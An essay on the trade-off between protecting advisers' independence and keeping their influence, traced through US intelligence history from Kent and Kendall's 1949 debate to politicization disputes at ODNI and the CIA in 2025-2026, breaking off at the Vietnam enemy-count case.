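# Adviser independence and adviser influence: does protecting advisers cost them a hearing?

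## What independence, influence and the trade-off between them mean

Governments, armies and companies employ advisers to find out the facts and report them to the person or body that makes the decision, called the principal. Intelligence analysts do this for presidents and ministers, scientists for regulators, and auditors for boards. An adviser who works closely with the principal may slant findings to please them, while one who keeps a distance may be ignored. Intelligence officers have argued since 1949 about which danger is worse, and the same question now arises for AI systems that advise their owners.

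A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John McCone, President Kennedy's Director of Central Intelligence and head of the CIA, received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam. The administration was eager to show progress in the war, and McCone's standing at the White House was already weak because the intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He sent the draft back and told the analysts to heed the military and civilian officials who were more hopeful, and they rewrote it. Months later, events had shown the first version to be right, and McCone apologized to the analysts and promised not to do it again. *The Perils of Politicization*, by Pillar, presents this as a case of an intelligence chief who had no influence left to risk. Yet *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis,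 2003) names McCone as the one person who doubted the Cuba estimate.

McCone stopped the analysts' first finding before it reached the White House, so officials there never had to reject it. If he had passed it on, Kennedy's officials might have changed course, or they might have ignored it. Any arrangement for advisers has to deal with both the danger that advice is blocked before it reaches decision-makers and the danger that they ignore it.

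### Kinds of independence

An independent adviser is protected from having the principal edit their findings, or reward or punish them for what they find. Independence covers several arrangements, and an adviser can have some without the others.

Secure tenure means that the principal cannot dismiss the adviser for an unwelcome finding. In *Public Opinion*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) called for a permanent research staff in each federal department. He held that its independence would depend on "funds, tenure, and access to the facts", because whoever can cut the money, dismiss the staff or close the files controls the findings. He proposed appointment for life, with dismissal only after a trial by professional colleagues. The money would come partly from a trust fund, so that a Congress that wanted to destroy the staff would have to repeal its charter openly rather than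 quietly cut its funding. The staff would be able to examine any paper and question any official.

Putting advisers in a separate organisation also protects them. Lippmann wanted investigators and executives to have different heads, separate recruitment and, where possible, different sources of pay. Agencies vary a good deal in how separate they are. *Producer-client paradigms for defense intelligence* (Pothoven, Rietjens and de Werd, 2022) compares two Dutch services. The defence intelligence service belongs to the Ministry of Defence and draws on its budget, and the ministry is arguably its most important customer. The civilian service belongs to the Ministry of the Interior but has its own budget, and the ministry is not one of its main clients.

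Promotion should be considered separately from dismissal, because an adviser with a safe job may still want a better one. Pothoven and colleagues point out that many military intelligence officers depend for their next posting on the armed services, which are also the customers for their work. Smaller rewards matter too. According to Pillar, a compliment from a senior policymaker is among the rewards analysts prize most, and such compliments go mostly to work that implies support for current policy.

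Independence also includes the freedom to choose which questions to study. A principal who sets every question can avoid an answer by not asking for it, without threatening anyone. Lippmann's right to examine all papers partly addressed this by letting staff investigate without being asked.

Freedom to publish gives the adviser an outside audience, meaning anyone besides the principal who also receives the advice, such as a legislature or the public. American intelligence officers mostly lack this freedom. If a president describes their findings misleadingly, Pillar writes, they have no licence to correct him in public, and if they tried they could be accused of pursuing a policy of their own. An outside audience makes a finding harder to suppress, but it also gives the principal more reason to shape the finding beforehand. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem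 of Politicization*, argues that leaders who have committed themselves to controversial policies bend intelligence, rather than simply ignore it, because they need public support and an intelligence agency's endorsement is unusually persuasive. Lamanna (2011), in *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance*, likewise proposes that less secrecy gives policymakers more incentive to interfere.

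The strength of some protections depends on who appoints the protector. The American intelligence community has an ombudsperson who looks into complaints that analysis has lost its objectivity. Zulauf, who has served as ombudsperson, explains in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the community, makes the appointment directly. That arrangement may work well against a meddling middle manager, but it looks weaker against pressure from the director.

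### Distance is something else

Distance is how separate an adviser is from the principal within the organisation, how far away they work and how rarely the two are in contact. People often treat distance as a synonym for independence, which causes much of the confusion in this subject.

The chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee is a close adviser whom the government has tried to protect. The committee brings together the heads of the intelligence services and senior officials from the policy departments every week, and it writes assessments for the prime minister and the cabinet. After the failure over Iraqi weapons, the official review under Lord Butler recommended a chair who was used to dealing with ministers at a very senior level and was "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". It did not ask for the chair to be moved further from ministers. Sir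 Richard Mottram, who had already been the top civil servant in several departments, got the job in 2005. A last post removes the hope of promotion, but perhaps not every wish to please. In 2002 Mottram had told a parliamentary committee, in remarks that Lamanna quotes, that the civil service was like "a rather stupid dog" that wants its master to love it.

An American ambassador whom Lippmann met during the First World War was the opposite case, a distant adviser with no protection. The president can dismiss American ambassadors at any time. Being an ocean away from Washington did not make this one candid, and he said that he never reported anything that would not cheer up the folks at home.

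Pherson and Pherson report that Carmen Medina, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, said in 2007 that analysts should not confuse neutrality, which implies some distance, with integrity, or assume that one depends on the other. If she is right, an adviser could work closely with a principal and remain honest, provided that the adviser had nothing to fear in that position.

### What influence requires

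Influence is the effect of advice on a decision. Sherman Kent, a leading figure in the CIA's analytic tradition, set out the parts of influence clearly when he discussed warnings in lecture notes from the early 1970s, which Davis published. He held that a warning is complete only when the recipient "hears, believes, and acts". It has failed if nobody reads it, if the reader does not believe it, or if the reader believes it but does not really absorb it.

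Kent meant that an official acts on a warning if the official at least calls colleagues together to discuss it, even if no new policy follows. An unchanged policy therefore doesn't show that the advice had no influence, since a principal can take a finding seriously and still decide, for other reasons, to carry on.

Kent also explained why warnings fail at each stage. Officials do not read everything because their "circuits are already overloaded". They disbelieve warnings because they know that analysts fear missing an event more than raising a false alarm, and so tend to warn too often. They hold back from acting because acting takes so much work. Even a minor crisis in a small country might draw in a hundred officers for meetings, memoranda and cables. Working closer to the principal would help advisers get read, and might help them be believed if familiarity breeds trust, but it would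 do little to reduce the work that acting requires.

Lippmann was more hopeful. He thought that people in power who face a fact too obvious to explain away can perversely ignore it, admit it and refuse to act, or adjust their behaviour to it, and that they most often adjust. He also thought that an expert's power came from keeping separate from the decision. An expert who takes sides is "soon discounted", because he has become another advocate for that side. On this view, distance gains the adviser a hearing, which is the opposite of what most later writers assume.

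### The proximity hypothesis

Stephen Marrin, an American political scientist, stated the usual version of the trade-off. His proximity hypothesis, quoted by Pothoven and colleagues, is that greater distance between intelligence and policy yields "a more accurate but less influential product".

The sentence joins two claims that need separate tests. The honesty claim is that distance protects candour. Testing it requires comparing what advisers reported with what they privately believed, or with what they would have reported from another position. The hearing claim is that distance reduces the attention advisers get, and the evidence for it lies in what principals did with the reports they received. There is a trade-off only if both claims hold. Advisers should move away if only the honesty claim holds, and move closer if only the hearing claim does. Marrin leans towards moving closer. According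 to Lamanna, he calls it a "myth" that distance shields American analysts from politicization, and thinks that it pushes their work towards irrelevance.

Marrin's wording is hard to test for two reasons. First, accuracy requires more than honesty. An analyst who never meets the principal may honestly answer the wrong question, or miss facts that only the principal's staff know, so distance could make advice more honest but less accurate. Second, close advisers can look more influential than they are. If an adviser adjusts a report to suit what the principal already meant to do, the principal will use and praise the report even though it had no effect on the decision.

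### Three ways the relationship fails

Rovner sorts the breakdowns between leaders and intelligence agencies into neglect, excessive harmony and politicization.

Neglect occurs when a principal ignores advice or picks from it only what supports a view they already hold. Rovner attributes this to ordinary psychology, since people with strong beliefs reinterpret contrary information to fit those beliefs or fail to take it in, and policymakers tend to arrive in office with strong beliefs.

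Excessive harmony is a state in which adviser and principal share assumptions and neither challenges the other. It can come from wishful thinking or from groupthink, which is a small group's wish to agree. Kent had seen it harden over time as people forgot that an estimate with odds of, say, three to one could be wrong. He thought the worst case was the "Siamese twin", an estimate that matches what its readers already think.

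Politicization means manipulating findings to fit policy preferences. The principal may do it directly, by offering rewards or threatening punishment, or indirectly, by letting people sense the preferred answer. Advisers may also do it themselves, to serve the principal's preferences or their own. Pillar thinks that direct pressure accounts for only a small proportion of politicization, and that most of it happens because intelligence officers know what their superiors would like to hear, as any attentive newspaper reader would, and know that those superiors can exclude or remove them.

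Soft politicization is a quieter form, in which advisers tone down or withhold unwelcome findings to keep access. A 2017 inspector general's report on US Central Command, which Pothoven and colleagues discuss, found no evidence that the command's intelligence leaders had systematically or intentionally distorted assessments of the campaign in Iraq and Syria. But some analysts had censored their own work because they believed it would clash with their leaders' account of the war.

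Charges of politicization need careful handling as evidence. Warner notes in a CIA journal that policymakers and legislators have used such charges to strengthen their side in policy debates. Politicization is also hard to distinguish from sincere agreement in practice. Pillar considers the mistaken estimate on Cuba politicized because the board that issued it knew that the opposite conclusion would have been unwelcome to an administration that had publicly played down the threat. Kent thought the estimate reflected a shared belief. After the crisis, he asked four of the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had thought at the time, and they said they had believed it. Both accounts may be true. The distinction matters for the remedy, because secure tenure helps advisers who are afraid to speak but not those who sincerely agree.

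### An invented example

The share of bad news that a principal heeds is the share the adviser reports multiplied by the share of those reports the principal heeds. In a made-up example, a close adviser reports 40% of the bad news he has and the principal heeds 90% of those reports, so the principal heeds 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or 36%, of the bad news. A distant adviser reports 95% of it and the principal heeds 30% of those reports, which gives 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or 28.5%. The principal heeds more bad news from the close adviser, even though he withholds 60% of it. The distant adviser would do better if the principal heeded more than 0.36 ÷ 0.95, or about 38%, of his reports.

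Kent's stages show how small a change might be needed. If the principal reads 75% of the distant adviser's reports, believes 80% of what he reads, and acts on half of what he believes, the result is the 30% figure. If he read every report and nothing else changed, the figure would rise to 40%, and the distant adviser would be ahead.

A third arrangement leaves the close adviser where he is but protects him, so that he too reports 95% of his bad news. If the principal still heeded 90% of what he reported, 85.5% of the bad news would get through, far more than in either of the other arrangements. The principal might heed less, because some of that attention may have been a reward for leaving bad news out. But the share heeded would have to fall from 90% to below 38% before the protection did net harm.

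All this treats reports as if they were alike and came one at a time. It leaves out false alarms, which in Kent's account use up an adviser's credibility, and Pillar's observation that annoying a policymaker once makes it riskier to do so again. The most serious omission may be the gravity of the news. Suppose the principal heeds the distant adviser half the time on ordinary bad news and 10% of the time on the gravest tenth of it. The average is 46%, well above the threshold, yet less than a tenth of the gravest news gets through. A close adviser might do no better with the gravest news, which is also the most tempting to withhold.

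Accounts differ on whether principals listen least when the news is worst. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the most important American estimates, warned the Bush administration that the insurgency in Iraq was deepening and that the American occupation was its cause. Robert Hutchings, then the council's chairman, is quoted in AEI's *The politicization of intelligence part 2* as saying that no one on the policy side wanted to consider it. But Steinberg, a former senior policymaker, maintains in *The Policymaker's Perspective* that most policymakers do not resist bad news if it is reliable and timely. He adds that they do resent an adviser who sees the job as listing obstacles and never points out an opportunity.

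## What intelligence officers have argued since 1949

Most later arguments start from a 1949 book, Sherman Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Kent was a Yale historian who spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. When the agency closed in 1945, its 1,500 researchers moved to the State Department, which soon scattered them among its regional policy bureaus, under the direct command of the officials there. Kent lost the fight against this change. His two superiors quit over it, and he followed in mid-1946, as Davis recounts in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*.

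### Kent's compromise

Kent expected several kinds of trouble if analysts worked under policy officials. The officials would borrow them for operational jobs, or ask so many small questions that no serious research got done. Research standards would slip, and nobody would coordinate work across regional desks. Kent thought good administration could fix these problems at least in part, but he saw no way to stop analysts from bending their findings towards what their bosses hoped or feared. He thought an office's "slant" or "line" on a question could have this effect, as well as grand national policy. Analysts already found it hard to reach sound judgements, and wondering which one the boss wanted would make it harder.

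Yet Kent also held that intelligence is useless if officials ignore it, whatever their reason. Analysts could help only if they knew what the policymaker was trying to do and had his confidence, so they had to seek what Kent called guidance. He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close, but he rejected the obvious remedy of letting policy offices absorb the analysts, which he wrote might prove "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient".

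Kent proposed instead to keep the analysts in a separate organisation, under different bosses, and to try every known way of acquainting them with policymakers. He did not expect this contact to come naturally. Policymakers doubted the quality of analysts' work and their willingness to take responsibility for it, and he joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer had probably survived the charge at Balaclava. He also thought that ties that worked well enough between junior staff became less dependable as the issue grew more important. If he was right, his compromise is weakest on the decisions where analysts most need a hearing.

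### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall was a political philosopher who had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA's early analytic office. In *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), his review of Kent's book, he welcomed it for describing intelligence work well enough that the public could start arguing about how intelligence should relate to policy in a democracy, but he disagreed with most of the rest.

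Kendall thought Kent's analysts would serve the wrong people. They would become research assistants to bureaucratic planners such as George Kennan at the State Department, whereas Kendall thought the picture of the world in the heads of elected leaders mattered most. He borrowed that phrase from Lippmann, whom Kent had also quoted with approval. By elected leaders he seems to have meant leaders in Congress as well as the president, which put him well outside official opinion at the time.

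Kendall also thought the profession was obsessed with prediction. Officials were ashamed of having failed to tell the Secretary of State the day and hour of a revolution in Colombia, as if events were already printed on a tape inside a machine and the analyst only had to read it out. He distinguished absolute predictions from contingent ones. An absolute prediction would be that General de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. Only a contingent prediction gives a policymaker something to do, because it lists the factors that will determine whether and when de Gaulle comes to power, and how outsiders could influence them.

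Analysts who work this way have to consider what their own government might do, which Kent's scheme discouraged. Kendall mocked research that had to stop at the three-mile limit of American waters even when the line of inquiry crossed it. He complained that intelligence reports therefore never considered any American policy except the one in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters.

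Kendall's method is a good one if the aim is to be heard. An official who is told which condition a plan lacks, and not just that the plan will fail, may be able to supply it. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, made a similar point from experience, that policymakers are more likely to take in what the United States can't do if the analyst also covers what it can. But Kendall's method, at least as Davis describes it, has no safeguard against the bending that Kent feared. Contingent predictions are also harder to check. If nobody acts on the listed factors, or acts on only some of them, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the analyst was right, and an analyst who wanted to please could take advantage of that.

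Later writers often describe the disagreement between Kent and Kendall as a great debate. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, writes that Kent won it. Davis found too little evidence to conclude that the debate took place. Kent and Kendall knew each other and both taught at Yale, and Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript. But Kent apparently did not think Kendall's criticism worth answering, then or later. Officials in the late 1940s mostly argued about what kind of central agency to build and how it should deal with departments' existing intelligence staffs. Supporters of a strong agency had a reason to play down its influence on policy, since critics warned that such an agency could threaten democracy. Davis concludes that Kendall spoke for almost nobody but himself. Few people seem to have compared the two men's arguments, so Kent's reported victory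 is poor evidence that his was better.

### Kent retreats and Gates advances

Kent returned to government in 1950, and from 1952 to 1967 he headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the government's most formal forecasts. Conditions in the 1950s suited his compromise. President Eisenhower met regularly with his National Security Council, and the briefing books routinely included the estimates, so officials had reason to learn what the analysts thought. For part of the decade, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been law students together, commuted together.

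Kennedy worked less formally than Eisenhower, and analysts often delivered their papers too late. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis in the 1960s, compared Eisenhower's system to football, in which the analysts got a play in every huddle, and Kennedy's to basketball, with all the players in constant motion. In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little respect for the CIA's analysis and bypassed the agency much more.

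The agency's influence fell as its distance from presidents grew, but presidents' habits also changed, so these decades don't clearly support the claim that protecting advisers makes them less likely to be heard. Nixon could have ignored analysts even if they had worked nearby. Davis, who worked at the agency, adds that its analysts became more inward-looking and assumed that good work would get attention by itself.

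Kent, too, put less weight on guidance in these years. He warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" to the policy departments would become advocates and "begin to serve power rather than truth". Cline and others at the agency resisted him and kept pressing for closer contact.

Kent's argument for this concerned influence as much as honesty. Analysts wish to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good, and he thought they should rank those wishes in that order. Analysts who put influence first, he argued, come to look like one more voice in the policy fight, and an unwanted one, and so lose the influence they wanted. A policymaker who dislikes an estimate will search it for signs that the analysts chose their conclusion first and arranged the facts to fit. If he finds any, he will tell everyone, and the analysts will lose credibility even with readers who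 did not object to the conclusion. Analysts who aim to be believed may still lose the argument, often for domestic reasons outside their field, but the policymaker who overrules them should at least feel uncomfortable about it.

This is a better argument against slanting than against contact. An analyst who attends policy meetings every day but never slants a finding gives opponents nothing to expose. Kent also needed to show that contact leads to slanting, which he seems to have feared without having much evidence for it. He did not hold the position consistently, either. In his lecture notes from the early 1970s on the stages of a successful warning, he blamed failed warnings on too much distance and wanted "more talk between the two".

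Robert Gates pushed the CIA to work more closely with policymakers again. He had served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986. In his view, the agency's analysts understood the workings of foreign governments but not of the one they served. He wanted each assessment to state its implications for American policy and, preferably, to identify an opportunity or threat facing the officials who would read it. He thought analysts belonged "down in the trenches with the policymakers". His position combined Kent's 1949 views on guidance with much of Kendall's programme.

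Many analysts preferred to keep working as they had been taught. Davis was then teaching a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures, and his students, who were experienced analysts and junior managers, regularly invoked Kent's name against Gates. Kent's views in the 1960s supported them, but his 1949 book had called distance from policymakers the greater danger. Kent wrote enough on both sides that Miller (2018), in *Intelligence and Policy*, cites him in support of little separation between analysts and policymakers, while Brown treats him as the founder of their separation.

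At the 1991 Senate hearings on Gates's nomination to head the CIA, witnesses said he had distorted assessments to fit hard-line views about the Soviet Union. He replied that the analysts had been arrogant and self-absorbed before his shake-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates' Fiery Rebuttal Shows His Darker Side*. One allegation shows how a manager can tilt analysis without altering a word of it. When American policymakers were eager to find Soviet involvement in the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II, Gates ordered a paper that would muster as much evidence of it as possible. The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence* points out that he never asked for a paper making the opposite case.

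Other testimony helped Gates. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* describes evidence that analysts in the Reagan years had reported findings the administration did not want to hear. They judged that Soviet military spending was levelling off, that Moscow was unlikely to start using chemical weapons in a war with NATO, and that Soviet missiles were less accurate than the agency had thought. These reports count against wholesale suppression, though a manager who lets unwelcome findings through can still commission papers on only one side of a question.

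The hearings provide less evidence about closeness between analysts and policymakers than both camps supposed. The pressure that witnesses described came down the CIA's own chain of command, and Gates could have given the same order to analysts who had never met a policymaker. Kent's separate organisation does not protect analysts from a chief who shares the policymakers' hopes.

After the Senate confirmed him, Gates spoke to CIA staff about politicization on 16 March 1992. By then an internal study had recommended training in objectivity, fewer layers of review, room for dissenting views, and a published procedure for complaints. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, Gates (1992) said that even the perception that its search for truth was tainted deeply troubled the agency. He also separated real politicization from perceived, and Pherson and Pherson quote him on "unwarranted concerns about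 politicization". Gates had obvious reasons to draw that distinction, since his subordinates had just accused him before the Senate, but it is still fair because an analyst can mistake a hard question for an order.

### The Cuba estimate as a test

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved an estimate on Soviet arms shipments to Cuba. The drafters, from Kent's office, concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought the Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Longer-range missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, they wrote, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed sites for longer-range missiles in Cuba.

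Kent gave two different explanations of the failure. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) denied that his analysts had neglected evidence. The CIA's inspector general later identified eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none had been available before the estimate was finished. Aerial photographs taken in September had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known that the American public was plainly angry about Cuba. Kent insisted that his analysts had read the American mood correctly and the Soviets had not. He added that no method could be certain to predict what a foreign government would do in such a situation.

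In the lecture notes that Davis published, Kent instead used Cuba as his best example of analysts and policymakers who were too close in their thinking, because they shared a hardened view of Soviet policy. He doubted that anything could be done about this. Davis was more hopeful and suggested exercises such as assigning someone to argue McCone's view that the missiles were coming.

Brown, a former intelligence officer, draws the opposite lesson. The United States had placed nuclear missiles in Turkey. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this intolerable and wanted the Americans to face the same threat. In Brown's view, Kent's team lacked the imagination to foresee this, and they were unaware of the American provocation "precisely because they were so independent of the policymaking process".

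If separation caused the mistake, people who were not separated should have done better. But the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union told Kent that they too had believed the estimate. Brown does not show that the analysts were unaware of the missiles in Turkey, and knowing about them would not have been enough to predict Khrushchev's response. His wider complaint has some merit, since people who study Soviet behaviour all day may forget that American behaviour is one of its causes. Kent's analysts took some account of this, however, when they wrote that a Soviet decision to send more offensive weapons would depend heavily on whether Moscow thought it could do so without an American military reaction. That is close to the contingent prediction Kendall had asked for, and it concerned something Washington could influence.

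Kent's later reading has a different weakness, which is that shared assumptions need not come from contact. Two groups who knew the same record of Soviet caution could easily have reached the same wrong answer on their own, so the case does not show that working closely with officials misled the analysts. Kent also had a stake in this reading, because he ran the office that made the mistake and may have found it easier to live with if everyone shared it. However, his four experts had little reason to confess to a mistake they had not made.

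Either side can cite McCone, who doubted the estimate, because he headed a separate agency and also had access to the president. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) offers another diagnosis, that Kent had too much faith in analysts' ability to forecast politics with scientific accuracy. If so, moving analysts closer to policymakers or further away would not have helped much.

One failure is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would take something like a comparison of several groups working from the same evidence at different distances from the White House. The case supports a narrower conclusion, that being close to the president did not give his own Soviet experts the idea the analysts lacked. This weakens Brown's reading more than it supports Kent's.

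### Briefers, secondments, standards and the ombudsman

American agencies have since built several arrangements meant to keep analysts useful without putting policymakers in charge of them. Some bring analysts closer to policymakers. Senior officials have a personal briefer who delivers intelligence face to face and brings back questions. Agencies also post liaison officers in other departments and lend analysts to policy offices for a year or two. Analysts on loan learn what a policy office needs, but their home agency remains their permanent employer, so they should be less tempted to please their temporary boss.

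The best-known evidence that this works comes from a commission Congress set up in the 1990s under former Defense Secretary Harold Brown. According to Davis, it found that high-level officials with a personal briefer, a seconded analyst or a liaison officer were generally satisfied with their support, while many others felt poorly served. This is useful evidence about access but weaker evidence about influence, since a satisfied official may not have changed any decision. It also doesn't show whether the analysis was honest, because flattering analysis can satisfy too. The officials with personal briefers were also more senior and probably got better service all round.

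The same commission judged the danger of politicization "real, but manageable" and thought irrelevance was the greater danger. A Council on Foreign Relations task force also said irrelevance was arguably the bigger problem. It wanted agencies to require a tour in a policy office before promoting anyone to senior rank. As Davis reports them, neither judgement was based on measuring the two dangers.

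The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research takes closeness further by working permanently inside a policy department. Miller, who spent 25 years there, says its analysts can attend most policy meetings and contribute intelligence, but avoid recommending a policy. The policy bureaus are not allowed to produce intelligence analysis. Percy Cradock, a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, described the ideal arrangement as adjoining rooms with "thin partition walls, as in cheap hotels", an image Miller likes. But Miller had trouble getting a hearing even in the same building. In 1994 Richard Holbrooke, the incoming head of the European bureau, told Miller not to bother him with streams of intelligence and to bring only what he needed, when he needed it. Miller considered this a recipe for failure.

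Other arrangements protect the analysis itself. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analytic work, such as separating evidence from assumptions. A 2004 law also requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished analysis is objective and free of political considerations. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the directive has the head of ODNI's analytic standards group also serve as the office's ombudsman. The CIA has its own ombudsman.

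Standards help because a reviewer can check an argument without guessing at the author's motives. The CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* adds that rigorous work answers the charge that analysts are pushing their own views, and that analysts should stand by a judgement that survives a tougher review. But standards don't determine who does the reviewing, and events since 2025 have made that a serious problem.

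In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council over an assessment of a Venezuelan gang. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) records that her office, ODNI, publicly said the dismissals were necessary to end politicization. In a later fact sheet, ODNI attributed them to leaks of classified information to reporters. It also accused the council's long-range forecasting group of violating professional standards in a draft report to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Officials thus cited a conflict with the President's priorities as part of their case against the report, although Directive 203 exists to keep analysis independent of such priorities.

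The CIA followed in February 2026 by retracting or revising 19 reports for bias, after an outside board that advises the president had reviewed hundreds. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a column in The Contrarian by a former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing, found no ideological advocacy in the three reports that the agency published in redacted form. The column may be right about those three, but outsiders cannot check the others.

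The CIA ombudsman's office still measures the problem through an annual survey of analysts. The survey is unpublished, but Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of Shane Harris's reporting in The Atlantic, describes the latest results. Markedly more analysts believed that political pressure was affecting objectivity than before President Trump returned to office, and many criticised Gabbard directly. Yet most were satisfied with their own managers, who they said still tried to protect independent analysis. The CIA says it remains committed to independent analysis. It is hard to know how much weight to put on the survey without the figures, but the reported results suggest that the pressure comes from the top, where an ombudsman has the least influence.

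Curlee briefed the vice president and served on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump. In *What They Want to Hear*, she argues that dismissals and revoked security clearances have taught officers to keep quiet to keep their jobs. If so, officers may file fewer formal complaints just as the pressure on them gets worse.

Review by several agencies, which the Brown Commission had counted among the checks that made closer contact safe, has weakened too. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, according to a Reuters report carried in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. The CIA has since resumed work on some of them, and a spokeswoman said that the agency participates fully.

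Gabbard also had a task force for rooting out politicization, which critics called a partisan tool. She told Reuters that she wound it down in February 2026 (*Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026). She resigned in June. Trump then told William Pulte, her temporary replacement, to shrink ODNI sharply and remove perceived political enemies, according to The Washington Times (2026). ODNI's ombudsman works inside that office. Some supporters of a smaller office, including Senator Tom Cotton, say ODNI has outgrown its original purpose. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, argue that it has become less rigorous and neutral, and that this harms national security.

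### How far to trust the witnesses

Almost everything in this argument comes from people who took part in it. The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology covering about fifty years, draws almost entirely on former policymakers and analysts. The policymakers in it tend to want regular contact and analysis that fits their deadlines.

Many of the writers also recommend the arrangement they knew best. Miller praises the bureau where he spent his career. Kent put more weight on independence while he was running a separate office. Gates learned what policymakers wanted while working at the White House, and later told analysts to provide it. This doesn't make them wrong, but their agreement or disagreement partly reflects where they had worked.

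The agreement of the 1990s is also weaker than it looks, because the five reports on intelligence that Davis reviewed from that decade were plainly not independent findings. Their general message was that analysts should be more useful to policymakers. Two former officials, Richard Kerr and Morton Abramowitz, sat on two of the panels. Davis himself belonged to another, and he testified to the Brown Commission that an analyst in no danger of politicization was probably not doing the job. The commission quoted the remark and agreed with it. Davis discloses all these connections.

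Testimony of this kind is good evidence that something can happen and of how it happens. Holbrooke's instruction to Miller, for example, is enough to show that an adviser down the corridor can be shut out. Testimony is poor evidence of how often such things happen, because analysts who shade their work without noticing cannot report it, and policymakers who never opened a paper cannot say what it would have changed. The dispute over 2025 and 2026 is also harder to judge because many of the critics are former officials, while most of the defence comes from the offices they are criticising.

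Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest or experience. The four Soviet experts gained nothing by admitting that they had believed the Cuba estimate, and Holbrooke's brush-off does not help Miller's case for little separation between advisers and policymakers. Kent's concession deserves more weight for the same reason. He had resigned from the State Department after it split up his research staff and put them under policy officials, yet in the book he finished drafting late in 1947 he still argued that too much distance from policymakers was a greater danger than too little.

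## Historical cases: does distance keep advisers honest?

Memoirs by intelligence officers show that leaders sometimes pressure analysts, but they can't show whether analysts who keep their distance are any safer from it. Rovner tried to find out by comparing six cases in his 2008 dissertation, which became the 2011 book *Fixing the Facts*. He started from the puzzle of why leaders pressure analysts at all. No law makes a president read an intelligence estimate, so a president who dislikes one can ignore it, whereas forcing analysts to rewrite it risks a scandal.

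### Four explanations and three pairs of cases

Two of the explanations that Rovner tested come from Marrin's proximity hypothesis. In the personal version, an intelligence chief who spends his days with the president's inner circle comes to share its hopes, and the president can exploit his wish to stay in it. In the organisational version, policymakers who work in the same body as the analysts can keep signalling which answer they expect. Another explanation is that agencies depend on leaders, who control their money, freedom to act and standing, and can threaten any of the three. An agency can be both personally and organisationally distant from the president and still depend on him.

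Rovner's own explanation, the oversell model, leaves out the adviser's position. He argues that leaders press for changes when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and a "critical constituency" opposes it. A critical constituency is any domestic group that could wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue lobby. Both conditions must hold, because a leader who has made no commitment can still change course, and one whose policy has no dangerous critics can tolerate a dissenting agency.

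When both conditions hold, the leader needs the country's security officials to look united. Intelligence agencies' support is especially valuable because people assume they know secrets that outsiders can't check. But honest estimates are full of doubts, which don't help win over sceptics, so leaders press the agencies to remove the doubts. Rovner expects leaders to intervene directly when commitment and opposition are both strong, and to rely on hints when either is weaker.

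He arranged the cases in pairs. President Johnson ignored unwelcome estimates on Vietnam in 1964, but in 1967 his officials forced a change in one. Presidents Nixon and Ford had very different attitudes to intelligence, but both administrations pushed estimates of Soviet forces in a more alarming direction. The last pair is the American and British governments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If closeness or dependence caused the pressure on advisers, it should have been worse where they were closer or more dependent.

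Officials rarely admit to politicization, so Rovner also needed a way to identify it. He treats documents that show pressure as the best evidence. Without them, he calls a case politicized only if several sources complained, the analysts suddenly abandoned their usual methods, and the final text hid doubt or disagreement.

### Enemy numbers in Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 the United States was fighting a war of attrition in Vietnam. It aimed to reach what officials called the crossover point, when the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. President Johnson's officials told the public this point was near, which made the official count of enemy forces politically important.

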